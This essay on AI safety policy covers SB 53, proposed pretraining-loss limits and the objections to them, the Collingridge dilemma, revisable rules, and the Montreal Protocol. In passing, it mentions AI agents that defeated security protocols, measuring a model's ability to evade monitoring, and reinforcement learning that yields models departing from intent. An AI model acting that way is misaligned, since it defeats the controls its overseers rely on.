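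Events in 2026 fit the idea of preparation reasonably well. After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations appeared in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under them, the state would set baseline standards for every AI company and require independent testing throughout training and use. It could also order a dangerous model shut down and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

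These are still recommendations. If California adopts them, it will have gone from voluntary frameworks to state standards in about four years, much faster than the FDA changed its definition of "healthy".

The frameworks were only part of the reason California tightened its law. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites recent incidents as background, including AI agents that defeated security protocols and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. California would probably have tightened its law after these incidents even if companies had published no frameworks. The frameworks supplied a vocabulary and a set of documents to build on. They may also have made two years of weaker rules easier to accept, though nobody has shown that a stricter law would otherwise have passed.

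Companies write most of the disclosures themselves, and Moses thinks their internal risk reports have consistently underestimated threats. If he is right, the evidence SB 53 collects for future lawmakers will be biased in the companies' favour.

### Pretraining loss as the next limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different number for the industry to use. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining. If a model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, its loss over n tokens is

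L = −(1/n) × (sum of ln p),

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better.

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on this kind of prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

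The advantage of this measure over the 10^26-operation threshold is that better algorithms don't bring a model under the limit. A developer that reaches the same loss with a sixth of the computing power is not exempt.

The limit would have to be set carefully because loss has been falling fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures OpenAI released for 13 models, all measured on text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If Pachocki's range is on the same scale, going from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken about eleven months at the old pace and would take about seven weeks at the new one, so an agreement that took a year to negotiate could be out of date before it was signed.

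Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one company divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, and the second model wrongly looks much closer to a limit. Dividing by characters fixes this, giving 0.2 for both, but the companies would also need to measure the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

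Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures in reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 sets out in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

His best objection is that loss doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's measure of overall ability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A compute threshold fails in the same way when a Claude model below 10^26 advances the frontier, except that the progress a loss limit misses comes from later training.

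Kaplan also thinks the limit would be easy to cheat. At almost no cost, a company could change how it trains a model to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A compute threshold is harder to cheat, because a company can get under it only by using less computing power or lying about how much it used.

His last objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce a model that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could then make AI more dangerous rather than merely fail to slow it down.

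These objections count against using loss as the only measure. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so the two men disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three are closer to what people worry about than a count of operations is. They are also harder for outsiders to check, and the last depends on internal records that companies don't normally show their rivals.

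## Acting early or waiting: the arguments, and designs that allow revision

Compute thresholds and loss limits both have known faults, but waiting for a better measure can also go wrong, for reasons the British scholar David Collingridge gave in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he concluded, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

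Waiting to regulate a technology can also lock in the absence of a rule, because the technology acquires defenders in the meantime. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes regulators trying to catch up with products that companies already sell widely and want to keep selling.

Parson thinks the dilemma is usually milder than it sounds. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways, for instance by emitting a gas that chemists already understand. Airlines and nuclear plants can add layers of protection without knowing which failure will come. If the danger comes from research, funders can pause the research, as with recombinant DNA. The hard cases are technologies that do harm in new ways, those whose harm depends on how people choose to use them, and those where one name covers many different things. Parson puts artificial intelligence in the last group, and it arguably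 belongs in all three.

### What is worth doing early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considers which work should come first and gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that it was the wrong kind, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 might well be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

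Other work gains from an early start. Changing a field's direction helps more the sooner it happens, and people who train early can use their skills for longer. An hour of recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end can't speed it up, though Ord was least sure about this. He concluded that people should concentrate first on growing the field and setting its direction, and leave most direct research for later.

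This advice depends on how much time is left. Ord used a survey in which experts' median date for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. By 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team thought very powerful AI might plausibly arrive by 2030, which would leave little time to build a field first. A safeguard is no use if it arrives after the danger, and *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that uncertainty about when a risk will arrive is itself a reason to prefer early work, other things being equal.

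The more awkward problem is that nearsightedness also affects the choice of direction. A person who sets a field's course in its first years knows no more than one who picks a research topic, and many more people are affected by the mistake. Growth is also hard to undo, and *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) uses it as one of its main examples. Ord acknowledges some of this when he warns that growing quickly could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

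Schubert's argument rests on option value, the expected value of having a choice available. Anyone with a white cloth can dye it black later, but getting a black cloth white again is much more work. The essay defines the reversibility of leaving state A for state B as

reversibility = 1 / (direct cost of returning to A).

A step that costs 100 to undo is therefore a tenth as reversible as one that costs 10. When a step is hard to reverse, Schubert sees reason to delay it or test it on a small scale first. But reversibility has no value to people who already know which option is best, or who can't learn anything more about which is best. A large enough benefit can also justify an irreversible step.

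### A rigid rule, a revisable rule or no rule yet

A small invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a danger will last ten years. A good rule would prevent $6 million of harm a year and a poor one only $1 million. Experts today have an even chance of picking the good rule, and after three years everyone will know which one it is. A government has three options:

- **Rigid rule now:** it keeps whatever it picks for all ten years.
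- **Revisable rule now:** after three years it tries to replace a poor rule, and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Reviews, lobbying and uncertainty cost $0.3 million a year.
- **Wait:** it does nothing for three years, then adopts the good rule.

In millions of dollars, the benefits are

rigid = 10 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1) = 35

revisable = 3 × 3.5 + 7 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5) − 10 × 0.3 = 46

waiting = 7 × 6 = 42.

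The 5 in the second line is the average yearly benefit after a poor first pick, 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1. Changing one assumption at a time gives different winners:

| Assumption | Rigid now | Revisable now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 35 | 46 | 42 |
| Officials replace a poor rule only 30 percent of the time | 35 | 37 | 42 |
| A poor rule adds $4 million of harm a year | 10 | 35 | 42 |
| Nobody learns anything in the first three years | 35 | 32 | 24.5 |
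| The danger lasts four years | 14 | 14.8 | 6 |
| While the government waits, there is a 50 percent chance that a careless group imposes a poor rule for all ten years | 35 | 46 | 26 |

Waiting works better if the early rule might do real damage, as the advice to keep peanuts from babies probably did, but it does much worse if the danger comes soon. A revisable rule is worth having only if people revise it. In the starting case, it does worse than waiting if officials replace poor rules less than 57 percent of the time, and if they never replace them, it is a rigid rule with extra costs.

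The example favors waiting in one respect, because it assumes that knowledge will improve whether or not there is a rule. But sometimes the rule itself produces the knowledge, as California's SB 53 is meant to do.

### When careful people hold back

MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, describes a common case for delay, which is that an action would be irreversible and people who don't take it now can still take it later. Often they can't, because someone else may act in the meantime. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that some group commits a field to a careless first standard, the chance of this happening within ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The group that moves first is also likely to be unusually confident, but not necessarily careful. In the example above, even a 22 percent chance of a careless rival makes waiting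 worse than the rigid rule.

In the 1920s American companies began adding lead to petrol, and for about forty years the leading authority on its safety was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the lead and car industries paid for. Collingridge used him as an example of a few experts dominating a field, and according to Genus and Stirling, Kehoe's findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had run into lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth, argued that people carried far more lead than was natural. Public health researchers with independent money could have tested Kehoe's limit decades earlier, but without them the question was treated as settled.

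80,000 Hours mostly urges newcomers to a fragile field to get training and advice before acting alone. It makes an exception for emergencies like COVID-19, when some people who could help didn't have a year to train first.

Rules that are easy to change raise the same worry about who acts next. Eckerström Liedholm points out in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions* that if later generations have worse values, people today may not want them to be able to undo a measure. Drafters of an early safety rule therefore have to decide who may change it, in which direction, and how easily.

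### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known example of a weak first measure that grew stronger. It protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, release chlorine there, which destroys ozone. Halons, used in fire extinguishers, release bromine, which also destroys ozone.

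The original limits were modest. According to EPA's *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, developed countries had to halve their use of CFCs by 1998 and hold halons at 1986 levels. CFCs last for decades, so the amount in the atmosphere would have kept growing even if emissions had halved. Soon after the signing, new data showed more damage than scientists had expected, and governments tightened the limits twice in five years.

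| Developed countries' limits | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Halve by 1998 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | None | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | None | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |

Two features of the treaty made this easier. Governments must reassess the limits at least every four years, after expert panels report on the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes. They can also use an "adjustment", which needs no new treaty, to tighten limits on substances already covered. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires them to seek consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The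 adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, normally six months after they receive formal notice.

Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting adopted both adjustments and an amendment on 29 June 1990, which allows a direct comparison. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records that the adjustments took effect in March 1991, just over eight months later. The *Amendment To The Montreal Protocol On Substances That Deplete The Ozone Layer* (1990) did not take effect until August 1992. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the latest in 2018.

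The limits themselves are flexible too. They apply to a weighted total for each group of chemicals,

calculated level = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its ozone-depleting potential),

where CFC-11 has a potential of 1 and CFC-113 one of 0.8. A country that makes 100 tonnes of each has a calculated level of 180. It can cut whichever chemical is cheaper to give up, and governments can adjust the weights when the science changes. Any country may also set stricter limits of its own.

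After the final deadline, the limit is zero unless governments agree that a particular use is essential. If they disagree, the zero limit stays, whereas disagreement under many safety laws leaves a weak rule in place.

### What the Protocol couldn't easily change

The adjustment power applies only to chemicals on the treaty's lists. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments didn't agree to cut HFCs until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) cites an estimate that these cuts will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and use of HFCs peaked only in 2023, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (UN Environment Ozone Secretariat, 2026). Governments could quickly adjust the limits on listed chemicals but took much longer to change the treaty's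 scope, as also happened with the recombinant DNA guidelines.

The definition of "production" has also caused trouble because it excludes feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals. Some feedstocks leak, and emissions have been larger than expected. According to research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock emissions and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years. NOAA (2026) still considers the long-term recovery on track, although the weather caused greater ozone losses in 2026.

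The treaty's design probably wasn't the main reason governments wanted tighter limits. Scientists had found the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and soon traced it to chlorine, and in 1988 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making them. With this evidence and substitutes on the way, governments might well have tightened even a more rigid treaty. The adjustment procedure saved about a year and a half on the limits agreed in London and, perhaps more importantly, meant that governments didn't have to persuade every country to ratify each new limit.

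DeSombre's *The experience of the Montreal Protocol* describes the treaty process in its subtitle as "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular". A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and instruments could measure both the chemicals and the damage. AI developers are also few, but no instrument measures how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. The European Commission's power to change the compute threshold in the AI Act resembles the treaty's adjustment procedure, but knowing when to use that power is harder without equally good measurements.

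### Do expiry and review clauses lead to revision?

The Protocol combined scheduled reviews with an easy way to act on them, but many laws have only the reviews. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office studied federal agencies' reviews of their existing rules and found that reviews required by law most often led to no change, while those that agencies chose to do led to action more often. This comparison is a little unfair, since agencies presumably choose to review rules they already doubt.

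A fixed schedule can still help when there is new evidence. It may partly explain why the American dietary guidelines dropped their 30 percent limit on fat so long before the FDA changed its definition of "healthy", though regulations are also harder to change than advice.

Expiry clauses, also called sunset clauses, put more pressure on lawmakers because the measure ends unless they renew it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. A survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney found that by 1990 about a third of the 36 had repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took so much time. Texas kept its law and has since closed about 40 agencies outright, but many of them were small, and the closures don't show that expiry dates improve rules.

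The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 shows how expiry dates can fail and how they can work. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance powers to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in early 2006. It kept renewing the power to demand business records, which the government was secretly using to collect phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, the next expiry date, in June 2015, forced Congress to act, and it ended the bulk collection. The earlier dates had achieved little because most of the public and many members of Congress didn't know about the bulk collection.

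Temporary laws also have drawbacks, as two American tax credits show. Congress let a tax credit for wind power expire at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003. In 2000, 2002 and 2004, developers installed 93, 73 and 77 percent less new capacity than in the year before. The permanent loss was smaller, because part of each drop came from developers rushing to finish projects before the deadline, but factories and their workers still had to cope with the swings. Congress extended the tax credit for research more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015, and each extension gave companies another reason to pay lobbyists.

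A deadline also gives leverage to anyone who can block a renewal. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, nearly shut down because its renewal became tied to a dispute over which toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session.

For safety rules, the greatest danger is that a good rule lapses by accident. A federal programme that made high-risk chemical plants guard against terrorists needed renewal by July 2023. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator blocked a quick vote and the programme lapsed, although nobody had shown that it was useless.

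This suggests using expiry dates for the parts of a safety law that are likely to become outdated, such as a number or a list of tests, but not for the duty itself. A stricter number could replace the old one if lawmakers do nothing. But most of the evidence comes from individual laws and simple counts. Few researchers have compared similar laws with and without these clauses, so nobody has a good estimate of the 80 percent figure the worked example depends on.

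### Replaceable parts and rival approaches

Collingridge preferred technologies whose mistakes can be found quickly and cost little to fix, so he favoured small units, low fixed costs and decisions made in steps. Replaceable algorithms in TLS follow the same principle. The drawback is lower efficiency, because large, specialised systems are often cheaper to run if they turn out to be the right choice.

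A part is replaceable only if an alternative exists, so someone has to fund one before anyone needs it. NIST did this with post-quantum encryption. Its main standard for agreeing on keys relies on lattices, and in March 2025 it chose a backup, HQC, that relies on error-correcting codes. HQC is slower and needs larger messages, so few people would choose it for its performance. It becomes valuable if someone breaks the lattice method, which seems a more reasonable worry since Anthropic's recent result on lattices.

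Funders of AI safety have a similar choice. In 2024 ARIA, a British government research agency, committed £59 million to work on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, an approach that most companies consider too slow. The approach may well fail, and funding it leaves less money for making today's models safer, which matters most if powerful AI arrives soon.

The longer funders wait to support a rival approach, the more expensive it becomes to support, as in Arthur's model with identical adopters. Money may not be enough, because outsiders stayed away from eminent biologists' subfields even when those biologists controlled few grants. A funder who wants a real alternative may have to pay people to develop it for years, and let someone who doesn't work on the main approach judge the results.
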